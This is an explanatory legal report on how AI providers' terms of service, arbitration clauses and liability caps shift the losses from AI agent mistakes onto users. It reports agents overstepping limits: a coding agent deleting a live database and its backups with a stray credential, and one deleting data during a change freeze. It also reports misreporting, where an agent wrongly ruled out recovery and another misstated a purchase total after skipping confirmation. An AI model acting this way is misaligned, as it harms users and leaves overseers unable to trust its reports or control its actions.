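# Arbitration clauses and terms of service as barriers to accountability for AI agent harms

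## AI agents, the harm they can do, and the ways to seek redress

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as making purchases, sending messages or changing files, rather than only producing text. Companies offer agents under terms of service, which are standard contracts that users accept without negotiation. Many of these contracts limit what a user can do after an agent causes a loss. They may send disputes to a private arbitrator, bar users from suing as a group, and make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Contract law and consumer law determine whether courts will enforce such terms. The terms may also leave companies with too little reason to build careful agents, which is partly an economic question.

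Definitions of an AI agent differ more in wording than in substance. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes a system that interprets open-ended instructions, plans the steps needed to reach the goal, and calls other tools to carry them out. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

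AI agents differ legally from chatbots because they can act without a person taking the final step. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, which limits the harm, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out. When an agent makes a mistake, the person may learn of it from an alert about a card charge. Some agents ask for confirmation before they act, while others run freely once the user has set them up. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect that difference to matter enormously when courts decide authority and liability.

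### The parties

An April 2026 incident involved nearly every kind of party that can matter in a dispute. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was the *user* of a coding agent called Cursor. The company behind Cursor was the *application provider* (from here on, the provider), which offers the AI product and writes its terms. Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the *model developer*. The agent acted on the servers of Railway, a cloud host. Railway was the outside business that received the agent's instruction and carried it out, as a *merchant or website* does when an agent shops or books. The car rental firms and their customers, who had no dealings with Cursor, were the *bystanders*.

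One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models and sell agents built on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so an agent can even be the user of another agent. But current law treats an AI system as property that cannot be a party to a lawsuit, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, so every claim has to name a person or a company.

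At PocketOS, the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume on Railway that held the live database. The deletion also erased the backups, all within nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

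Railway, the cloud host, then restored the data, apparently in full, and changed its system so that deletions ordered by software can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made through its dashboard already could. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) included no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, which supplied the AI, about their part. PocketOS and its customers bore the outage, and there is no public record of a payment from either supplier. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote at the time that his company had contacted lawyers.

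### Three kinds of harm

PocketOS's case was a *loss to the user*, in which the user loses money or data because the agent does something they did not ask for or did not want. Wrong purchases and deleted files are typical, and make up most of the documented incidents with agents so far.

*Injury to a person* means physical or psychological harm, including death. An agent could cause it by reordering a prescription at the wrong dose. The sums at stake are far larger here, and the law treats victims more favorably.

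*Harm to outsiders* falls on people who never accepted the provider's terms. They include the rental firms' customers and a person whose photos an agent called OpenClaw used without permission for a fake dating profile, a case listed in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that another OpenClaw agent sent its owner, the engineer Chris Boyd, and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, who, unlike Boyd, had not chosen to install the software. The categories overlap, since an outsider can also suffer an injury, but each raises its own legal difficulty. For users it is usually the contract, and for outsiders it is the absence of one.

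### Who has paid for users' losses

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler logged in to grocery services that had a credit card on file so that Operator could search them. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Tip, delivery and fees brought the total to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it did not ask. The company acknowledged the mistake and promised stricter confirmation rules. The charge went to Fowler's card, and Fowler mentioned no refund.

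Larger losses have come from coding agents. In July 2025 an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to block all changes. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had stored records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies there. The agent's messages wrongly ruled out recovery, but Lemkin retrieved the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund, according to NDTV, and announced a separation between test and live databases. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code deleted two and a half years of data, including backups, while the developer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to a new server, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

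Consumer agents have since moved well beyond buying groceries. Instinct, an assistant that people use by text message, cancelled a flight when its user had asked only for the cancellation terms, and a man in Los Angeles paid $200 over a restaurant booking he had not authorised. Both accounts appear in Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) and rest on users' own posts on X, so they call for more caution than Fowler's itemised bill.

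Most users who want such money back will try the shop first and then the card company, the order that the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, recommends in *How can I get a refund on a product or service*. A card company can reverse a charge, but the rules don't fit purchases by agents well. Banks tend to treat these purchases as authorised because the customer authorised the agent, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). Its main source, Aaron Painter, runs a company that sells identity checks and so has an interest in the problem. Kiplinger named American Express as the only card provider then offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

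Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that large banks were telling customers they would be on their own if an agent made a mistake or was hacked. A month earlier, Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, described Bank of America limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for the payments they authorise. A shop might still refund a loyal customer out of goodwill, as one interviewee told Fortune (2026), but it doesn't have to if it delivered exactly what was ordered. A user who gets no refund has to turn to the law.

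### The legal routes

To win a *contract claim*, the claimant must prove that a binding contract existed, that the other side broke a promise in it, and that this caused a loss. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, win or lose, while in much of Europe the loser pays a good part of both bills. A claim against the provider depends on what the provider promised, and the major providers promise little. Their current terms make the user responsible for an agent's actions, according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*. A user who bought the agent from someone else may have no contract with the model developer.

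A user with a claim against the merchant would have to argue that the purchase was never binding because the agent exceeded its authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) treats whether the agent did so as the threshold question in any dispute, and the answer depends on records. Fortune (2026) explained in August that shops may be able to tell which company's agent placed an order but not which particular agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to fill part of this gap with cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions and the final purchase.

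Good records will not settle every case. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that follows the user's instructions fully but books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags, which leaves it unclear whether the user authorised that ticket. *AI Agents and the Law* raises the possibility of an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and pays the higher price because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The records would look perfect, and the user might never learn that there was a loss to claim.

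A *negligence claim* needs no contract, so it is the natural route for people who have none with the defendant. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada owed such a duty to Jake Moffatt, a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Manatt, in *AI Gone Wild*, recounts that the airline had tried to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Moffatt recovered about $483, plus roughly $93 in tribunal fees and $26.80 in interest, according to the AI Incident Database. The case shows that a small claim can succeed in an inexpensive forum, but it concerned an airline's own chatbot and does not settle the liability of the AI company behind an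 agent.

Proving that an agent was carelessly designed is harder than proving that a web page was wrong. The provider holds the evidence on testing, known failures and missing safeguards, so the claimant needs a court to compel its disclosure and an expert to interpret it. US injury lawyers usually advance these costs and take a share of the award, often about a third, or nothing if they lose, so they pick cases with large damages. US courts also mostly refuse negligence claims for *pure economic loss*, meaning loss of money with no injury to a person and no damage to property. That rule leaves Fowler with a contract claim for the eggs. PocketOS could argue that deleted data is damaged property, a point on which courts have divided.

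A claimant bringing a *product liability claim* must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused injury or property damage. The defect may lie in how the maker built or designed the product, or in a missing warning. Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness, although many US states judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. The defendant could be the developer, the company that deployed the agent or an intermediary, depending on where the fault arose. Experts are again the main expense, and lawyers again work for a share of any recovery. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and the bar on pure economic loss applies here too.

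A *class action* is a procedure for bringing these claims on behalf of many people at once. The lead claimants must prove the claim and also show that the group's cases raise common questions, which in most US actions for money must outweigh the individual ones. The lawyers carry the cost and collect a fee from the settlement or award, subject to the court's approval. This is close to the only kind of lawsuit that makes financial sense for a $31.43 loss, since an hour of a lawyer's time costs several times as much as the eggs. Agent errors may be hard to group because each user gives different instructions, though a confirmation step that failed in the same way for thousands of people would be a much better candidate.

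*Arbitration* replaces the judge with a private decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides. The claimant must prove the same things as in court, usually with less access to the company's documents and almost no chance of appeal. Under the common US consumer rules, the user pays a modest filing fee and the company pays most of the rest, so a single small claim can cost the user less than a lawsuit would, while costing the company far more than the refund the user wants.

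In a *regulator's action*, a public agency brings the case at public expense. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, must show that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair to consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has declined to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, takes this as a sign that responsibility will fall on the people who designed the agents' instructions and granted their authority. An injured user can file a complaint but cannot make the agency act, and money the agency wins does not always reach the people who lost money.

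### What liability is for

Legal liability has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation shifts a loss from the person who suffered it to whoever should be responsible for it. Deterrence works because a company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. A refund to one customer who complains loudly does little to deter the company, while a fine paid to the treasury may deter it but leaves the people harmed without compensation.

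Publicity can also put pressure on companies. OpenAI, Replit and Railway all announced new safeguards within days of the incidents above, without a court order. But Fowler writes for a national newspaper, and the press picked up Lemkin's and Crane's posts on X. A user with no audience who loses $200 has only the terms of service and whatever rights remain under them.

The rights people keep depend partly on whether they agreed to the terms. An arbitration clause or a limit on damages can bind a user who clicked "accept". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that contracts cannot always override statutes or remove the basic duties owed to third parties, so people such as the car rental customers are in a different position. The wording of the contracts is the starting point for working out which routes to redress the terms close, for whom, and whether closing them makes agents less safe.

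## What the contracts of AI products say

Earlier studies of AI companies' terms each covered only a few suppliers. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, August 2026) was the first large count, covering the terms of 86 products, from ChatGPT to little-known image generators. It shows how common the general restrictions are, but it did not look for clauses about agents. The providers' own pages show what companies have since added for agents.

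### A count of 86 products

Law professors Newman and Sawicki combined two lists of AI products. The venture capital firm a16z had ranked the fifty most visited generative AI websites, and the law firm Jayaram Law had listed the products its clients most wanted to track. The lists named 101 products, one of which then shut down. The professors removed eight because the companies did not seem to rely mainly on public terms, and six more, mostly cloud infrastructure, because they raised different copyright issues. Research assistants downloaded the documents between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set, searching for 16 kinds of clause about disputes, and the professors reviewed the results.

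The paper is a working draft dated 19 August 2026, and some percentages in its text don't match its tables. For example, a footnote gives 51% for arbitration clauses and 47% for class-action waivers, while the tables give 54.7% and 51.2%. The table figures are more reliable because they match the underlying counts of 47 and 44 products.

| Clause | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause | 47 | 54.7% |
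| Class-action waiver | 44 | 51.2% |
| Term voiding negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Exclusion of warranties (promises about quality) | 84 | 97.7% |
| Fixed or capped damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Exclusion of whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Right to change the terms without the other side's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| Indemnity owed by the user to the provider | 75 | 87.2% |

Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers are less common in the terms of AI products than elsewhere online. The legal scholar Andrea Boyack surveyed 100 firms in other industries and found arbitration clauses in 66% of their terms and class-action waivers in 65%. Geography may explain part of the gap, since the terms of 19 of the 86 AI products send disputes outside the United States. Of the 44 products with a class-action waiver, 41 also require arbitration.

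Thirty-six of the 47 arbitration clauses leave some claims to the courts, and 31 of those let either side use small claims court. Twenty-eight sets of terms have an exception for intellectual property claims, which Newman and Sawicki describe as a novelty compared with other industries. This exception lets a provider ask a judge to stop someone from copying its software, but a user could also rely on it if the provider misused their artwork.

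The 84.9% figure for negligence combines very different wordings. Some terms only have the user accept the service "at your own risk". Others deny all liability for anything that results from using the product. Newman and Sawicki had not seen language that sweeping in earlier studies, and they consider its enforceability unclear. The figure therefore measures how many providers have tried to avoid negligence claims, and is weaker evidence of how many would succeed.

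Caps on damages come in three forms. The most common, found in the terms of 41 products, uses both a fixed sum and the amount the user has paid, typically whichever is greater. Another 24 products use only the amount paid, which is zero for a free product. Seven use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500. The terms of nearly all the products also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" damages, meaning knock-on losses such as business lost after an agent deletes data.

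Even a user who read all these terms could not count on them staying the same. The terms of 76 of the 86 products expressly let the provider alone change them. Forty-seven products allow changes without meaningful notice, and some companies only update the "last revised" date on the page. Several of the largest providers have rewritten their terms since the researchers finished collecting them, partly because of agents.

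### Clauses written for agents

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated 13 November) covers "dots", the company's name for a kind of agent, and related features. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on their behalf. They must supervise it to a degree that suits the task, including by setting limits and reviewing what it does. They are also responsible for transactions made on their behalf, must give "appropriate purchase guidance" and monitor their accounts, and should promptly report errors to the bank or payment company.

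This last instruction may not help much, because banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as authorised. A user whose agent buys the wrong thing can follow OpenAI's instructions, complain to the bank within minutes, and still bear the loss.

Some shops have adopted the same rule. Street (2026) reported that Target, the US retailer, treats purchases by an AI agent like those the customer makes in person. Target made the change on 22 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026), as it prepared a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini model. Target's terms do not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Because Target is both the merchant and the provider of that assistant, the customer has no other company to blame and has already accepted the charge.

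SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok assistant. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, define "Agentic Actions" to include web browsing, running code, sending messages, changing files and dealing with outside services such as banks. The terms make the user responsible for all of these actions and for "any consequences, costs, or liabilities arising therefrom". SpaceXSI does not promise that any such action will be accurate, safe or legal.

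The social network X offers Grok inside its own app under separate terms, which it changed on 9 October. X wrote in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) that the new wording would "better reflect" users' responsibility for features that perform "autonomous actions" on their behalf. X presented this as a clarification, and it may well be one, since most providers already held users responsible for everything that happened under their accounts. Still, the new wording makes it harder for users to argue that the terms hold them responsible only for what they do themselves.

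Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use the word "Actions" for things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. Users also acknowledge that actions may not "operate as you intended" and agree not to rely on one without confirming its accuracy. This is reasonable advice for a written answer but harder to follow for an action, which may have taken effect before the user has anything to check.

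These clauses leave some room for argument when an agent ignores its instructions. OpenAI's clause covers actions taken on the user's behalf, and a user could argue that a purchase made against an explicit instruction was not on their behalf. SpaceXSI's terms make the user responsible for agentic actions in general in one sentence, but only for those "you direct" in another. US courts often interpret ambiguous wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it.

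Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which cover an agent for business use, leave much less room. The customer is solely responsible for everything the agent does, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The only exception is for losses that the provider directly causes through gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, or wilful misconduct. Other parts of the same document deal with the safeguards:

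- Approval steps and automated reviews are "aids only", and the provider is not liable for an action they fail to stop.
- Customers must arrange human review before the agent spends money, deletes data, changes permissions or contacts outsiders.
- Several bots belonging to one user may share files, browser sessions and login credentials, and the customer must not treat them as separated for security.
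- When the agent makes a phone call, the customer is legally the caller, and must cover the provider's losses if someone makes a claim over it.

These terms would be severe if applied to the incidents in the previous section. Under wording like Cursor's, Geoffrey Fowler would have no claim for the eggs over the skipped confirmation step unless the provider had been grossly negligent, and PocketOS would be responsible for its agent's use of the stray digital key. PocketOS was using a different Cursor product, so the Grok Bot terms don't govern its case, but they show how a provider assigns responsibility when it has considered such cases.

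Google's terms for its business products contain a shorter version. Under the *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, the customer is "solely responsible" for deciding whether agents suit the task, giving them access, supervising them and all the actions they perform. The *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition contain nearly the same sentence.

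### Consumer terms side by side

The providers' terms all make the user responsible for what the agent does, but they differ much more on where the user can bring a complaint. The table covers US consumer terms, since European users of these services have separate versions. OpenAI's entries combine its agent clause with its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January. The cap for X comes from its January 2026 terms, as reported in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

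| Provider | Where disputes go | Opt-out window | Class-action waiver | Liability cap | Who answers for the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Arbitration, or small claims court | 30 days | Yes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | User |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Courts in San Francisco | Not needed | No | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | User |
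| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Courts in two Texas counties, with arbitration as a fallback | None | Yes | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater | User |
| X | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback | None announced | Yes | $100 per dispute | User |

OpenAI's opt-out window opens when a user creates an account and again for 30 days after any change to the arbitration terms. A user who opts out only of a change stays bound by the last version they accepted. OpenAI also promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. SpaceXSI promises only to update the date at the top of the page and treats continued use as acceptance, a practice that Newman and Sawicki do not consider meaningful notice.

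SpaceXSI's terms, unlike most, prefer courts to arbitration, but only courts the company has chosen. If a judge refuses to enforce that choice, the dispute goes to a retired federal judge acting as arbitrator in Tarrant County, Texas. The arbitrator cannot order the company to stop doing something, and the proceedings are confidential. Under the terms, federal claims expire after one year and state claims after two years and a day. Only ten of the 86 products in the 2025 count have terms that set their own time limit for claims.

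The same clauses let SpaceXSI's affiliates X, Cursor and SpaceX rely on the choice of Texas courts, and users give up the right to join a class action against them. On paper, someone who signed up for Grok to ask a few questions has accepted terms that Cursor could invoke in a later dispute about a coding agent. The choice of courts and the fallback to arbitration also apply to disputes that were already pending. X's October update extended its waivers to affiliates too, and Social Media Today pointed out that sexual abuse survivors were then pursuing a class action over images generated by Grok.

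Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, although a commercial tracker reported one in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* quoted the clause's supposed wording, described a 30-day opt-out by email, and rated the finding "high confidence". On Anthropic's own page, Section 13 of the terms sends disputes to the state or federal courts in San Francisco, and the terms do not ban class actions.

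The terms are very unlikely to have gained and then lost a clause in the spring, since the page still carries its original effective date of 8 October 2025. ConductAtlas captured the document again on 21 October 2026, and that copy has the same date and names the San Francisco courts. ConductAtlas has also withdrawn clauses it had published from these terms, and it labels its current summary as generated by a model and not read by a person. The provider's page is a better source for anyone deciding whether they can sue.

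Microsoft's Copilot terms are closer to OpenAI's. The version that Newman and Sawicki collected in 2025 required binding individual arbitration for almost every dispute except those over intellectual property, and allowed individual claims in small claims court. Microsoft was also one of only two providers in the sample to apply the law of the user's home state instead of its own. Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in agent, likewise sends disputes to arbitration first, according to wording quoted by ConductAtlas. Google's liability cap is slightly more generous than the others. According to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap ($200)*, it is the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

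Suppose a user loses money because of an AI agent after paying $20 a month for two years. The cap on what the company would owe is $120 at Anthropic, $240 at OpenAI and Google, and $480 at SpaceXSI, whose clause has no time window. Fowler's $31.43 grocery bill is below all of these caps. The $200 that a man in Los Angeles lost over a restaurant booking is above Anthropic's cap but below the others. For users of free versions, the cap falls to $100 at all of these companies except Google.

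The caps therefore hardly matter for a wrong purchase, where the obstacle is the cost of bringing any claim, but they do matter for a deleted archive or an injury. For lost data, the exclusions may limit recovery even more than the caps do, because OpenAI and SpaceXSI both list loss of data among the damages they will not pay. Anthropic goes further and excludes direct damages too, which on its face leaves almost nothing for the cap to limit. SpaceXSI also denies responsibility for personal injury. All of these clauses apply only as far as the law permits, which varies widely by state and type of harm.

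OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, while Anthropic and SpaceXSI also require one from individuals. A Claude or Grok user could therefore, in principle, have to pay the provider's legal costs if the agent harmed a third party who then sued.

### Terms for coding agents

The terms for coding agents follow the same pattern. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit, Claude and OpenAI's products. Two researchers coded the documents independently and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. The study was published in May, but the researchers last checked the documents in February, before several of the agent clauses described above appeared.

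All nine providers give users broad rights over the code the tool produces, generally including ownership, and make them responsible for whether it is correct, lawful and safe. The providers differ more in how they pass on the cost of claims by outsiders. Replit requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of the platform. Cursor's indemnity is narrower, covering unauthorised use, breaches of law or of other people's rights, and content the user submits. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asks users to cover claims over their inputs and outputs.

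Anthropic's consumer terms both cap the company's liability and require users to indemnify it, so Treude overstates the difference when contrasting Anthropic's cap with these indemnities. Anthropic's indemnity covers any claim related to the user's use of the service or of Claude's actions, so it is at least as broad as Replit's.

The documents Treude studied treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what the user meant, however much the agent decided for itself. Treude finds this coherent for a tool that suggests a line of code for a programmer to accept or reject. It fits much less well when the tool plans and carries out a long series of changes, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze. Treude described only Anthropic as anticipating this kind of delegated work. Newer clauses from OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Cursor do address it, and all hold the user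 responsible.

Treude also found that the obligations rarely appear in the product itself. A developer has to supervise the agent and verify its output under a document they probably saw once, when they opened the account.

### Business contracts

Business customers get more protection than individuals, but mostly against infringement claims rather than harm caused by agents. OpenAI promises to indemnify companies that use its API (the interface for building on its models) or ChatGPT Enterprise if an outsider claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The promise has six exceptions. For example, it does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was infringing, modified it, or switched off or ignored a relevant safety feature. It also excludes features in beta or preview, the stage at which new agent functions are often first released.

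Individual consumers mostly get no equivalent. Only two of the 86 products in the 2025 count, Adobe Firefly and the much smaller SummarizeBot, promised to indemnify users against copyright claims over the output. Newman and Sawicki contrast this with public statements by well-known providers that could lead ordinary users to believe they are covered.

The indemnity in business terms is of little use when an agent causes harm, because it is for infringement claims. A company whose agent deletes its customer records has no such claim to pass on to the provider. The agent clauses in Google's business terms and in Cursor's Grok Bot terms put that loss on the customer as firmly as the consumer versions do.

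Businesses that pay more have a higher liability cap. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms require arbitration and limit recovery to what the customer paid in the past twelve months. A company spending $5,000 a month could recover up to $60,000, if the contract allowed recovery for that kind of loss. A small firm that pays a few hundred dollars a year for a coding agent is hardly better off than a consumer, and often worse off, because many consumer protection laws don't cover it.

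Large customers can negotiate their own terms. Newman and Sawicki left four enterprise products, including IBM's Watson, out of their sample because their vendors typically rely on private documents. A large bank may have persuaded its supplier to pay for some of an agent's mistakes, but those contracts are confidential, and the published terms would not show it.

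## How people become bound by terms, and what happens when an agent clicks for them

These clauses bind only people who agreed to them. The Federal Arbitration Act requires US courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, but state contract law determines whether the two sides made one, and the company has to prove that they did. In 2026 the company behind Grok twice failed to prove that a user had accepted its terms. AI agents add a further difficulty, because an agent rather than a person may now click "Place Order" at a shop's checkout.

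### What counts as agreeing online

Terms can bind people who never read them. In August the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated California's test for when this happens. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the consumer must do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. If both conditions hold, the terms bind an adult who never opened them, though children can usually cancel their contracts. A company can also rely on proof that the user actually knew about the terms.

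In *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described four common designs:

| Design | How the user supposedly agrees | Usual result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using a site that links to its terms somewhere | Not enforced |
| Sign-in wrap | By clicking a button such as "Continue" near a notice that this accepts the linked terms | Depends on the screen |
| Clickwrap | By ticking a box or clicking a button that states agreement | Enforced |
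| Scrollwrap | By scrolling through the full text and then clicking to agree | Usually enforced |

Most of the litigation is about sign-in wraps. Katherine Chabolla bought a discounted trial of a gym subscription from ClassPass, which paused its charges during the pandemic and later resumed them. Three of the sign-up screens carried a notice about the terms. On one, the notice read "By signing up you agree", but the button under it was labelled "Continue". Two of the three judges held that Chabolla had never clearly agreed to the terms, while Judge Bybee thought she had agreed three times.

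An easy-to-see notice can still fail to bind a user whose click means something other than agreement to the terms. In July 2026, a California federal judge refused to send a LaserAway customer to arbitration even though the notice was conspicuous, according to TCPAWorld's *"Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026).

Judges also consider the kind of transaction. Someone who opens an account can expect a continuing relationship with rules, while a one-time buyer has less reason to look for terms. This tends to help AI providers, whose users mostly have accounts, more than shops with a guest checkout.

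Appeals courts have reached opposite results on similar screens. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two rulings from this year on notices placed below the button. The Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce the terms of a video service, Zeus, because the notice was in small gray text beneath large red subscription buttons on a cluttered screen. The Sixth Circuit enforced the terms of a mortgage referral site. It called the question close, but the link was blue, the notice was directly under the button, and the customer was giving personal information for a financial service.

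Courts are more likely to enforce a company's terms if the screen presenting them is simple. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* reports that a California court enforced the robotaxi company Cruise's arbitration agreement, which its app presented on a screen with two sentences and an arrow button.

### The Grok sign-up screen

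Austin Skaggs, a Californian, sued the company now called SpaceXSI in May 2026, accusing it of passing private Grok queries to third parties. The company asked the court to move the proposed class action to Texas, as its terms require. Skaggs argued only that the company had never given proper notice of the Texas clause, not that the clause was unfair.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page. It had a black background and the words "Create your account" above four buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. The line "Already have an account? Sign in" came below the buttons, followed by empty space. The sentence "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy" appeared in gray at the very bottom, with both document names underlined in white.

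Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the transfer on 13 August. Several features decided the matter:

- The notice was far from the buttons, and a new user would probably stop at the line for people who already had accounts.
- The white links barely differed from the light gray text around them, and other text that was not a link was white too.
- The only bright color on the page was Google's logo, which drew the eye away from the notice.

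The company also argued that Skaggs had agreed again with each query, because the chat page carried the notice "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". But the query box was in the top third of the page, while the notice was at the bottom and its links were not underlined. Freeman accepted that a reasonable user would have expected some terms, since Skaggs had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly for sensitive matters, but this did not make up for the poor notice.

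On 22 October another judge in the same federal district followed Skaggs in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, this time refusing arbitration. The plaintiffs say the company tricked people into automatically renewing subscriptions to SuperGrok, its paid chatbot. Rose had opened a free account in March 2025 with the "Sign up with email" button, the second of the four, and had no reason to read further down. The judge pointed out that other companies that had won with muted notices on uncluttered pages had made users explicitly acknowledge the terms. The judge added that a notice at the edge of the screen is easy to miss on a computer, unlike on a phone.

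In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) notes another possible flaw, which is that the notice referred to "continuing" while the buttons used the words "sign up".

A week earlier, SpaceXSI's affiliate X won a similar dispute in New York. Chen, who had no lawyer, sued over the closing of an X account, and X asked to move the case to Texas. X's sign-up page had a blue, underlined link to the terms near the "Create My Account" button. In October 2024, Chen had also clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about an update to the terms, which contained the Texas clause. Chen did not dispute either fact, and the judge ordered the transfer.

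Goldman doubts that clicking "Got It" amounts to acceptance, because nothing in the pop-up indicated that it did, and suspects that a competent lawyer might have won. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that such a pop-up is enough by itself. X's better page design and the lack of a factual dispute may have mattered as much.

Freeman acknowledged that the company and its affiliates had won earlier cases. In two of them, including one brought by Ashley St. Clair, the plaintiffs admitted having seen the terms. In another, the links were blue and sat between the buttons.

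The Skaggs and Rose rulings may not help users for long. A checkbox would end most of these arguments, and Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* calls the necessary changes trivially easy. But until the company makes them and gets existing users to click again, people who signed up through the old screen have a good argument that none of the terms apply to them, including the clause making them responsible for whatever Grok does as an agent. Neither judge had to decide whether that clause applies.

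### Changed terms and continued use

Many people opened their accounts before providers wrote their agent clauses, so the provider has to show that these users accepted the new terms. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms. KQED also reported that plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the company behind Grok was relying on terms it had revised during the lawsuit. One of their clients had opened an account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions.

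An emailed notice followed by use of an app may be enough to bind someone to new terms, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026). The plaintiffs say stalkers used Tile's tracking devices to follow them. In October 2023 Tile emailed all account holders a link to new terms and said that anyone who used its apps after 26 November would be agreeing to them. One plaintiff found the email in a spam folder the following January, and another never knew that Tile had sent it. Both later opened the app, one to look for a stalker's device. The court held that they had accepted the new terms and sent the whole dispute to arbitration.

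Tile's earlier terms had promised not to enforce important changes to the arbitration section unless users expressly agreed. The judges held that opening the app after such an email was express agreement. They criticised Tile for not using a pop-up, and wrote that a mass email will not always be enough. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it shows how little a user may have to do to be bound by new terms.

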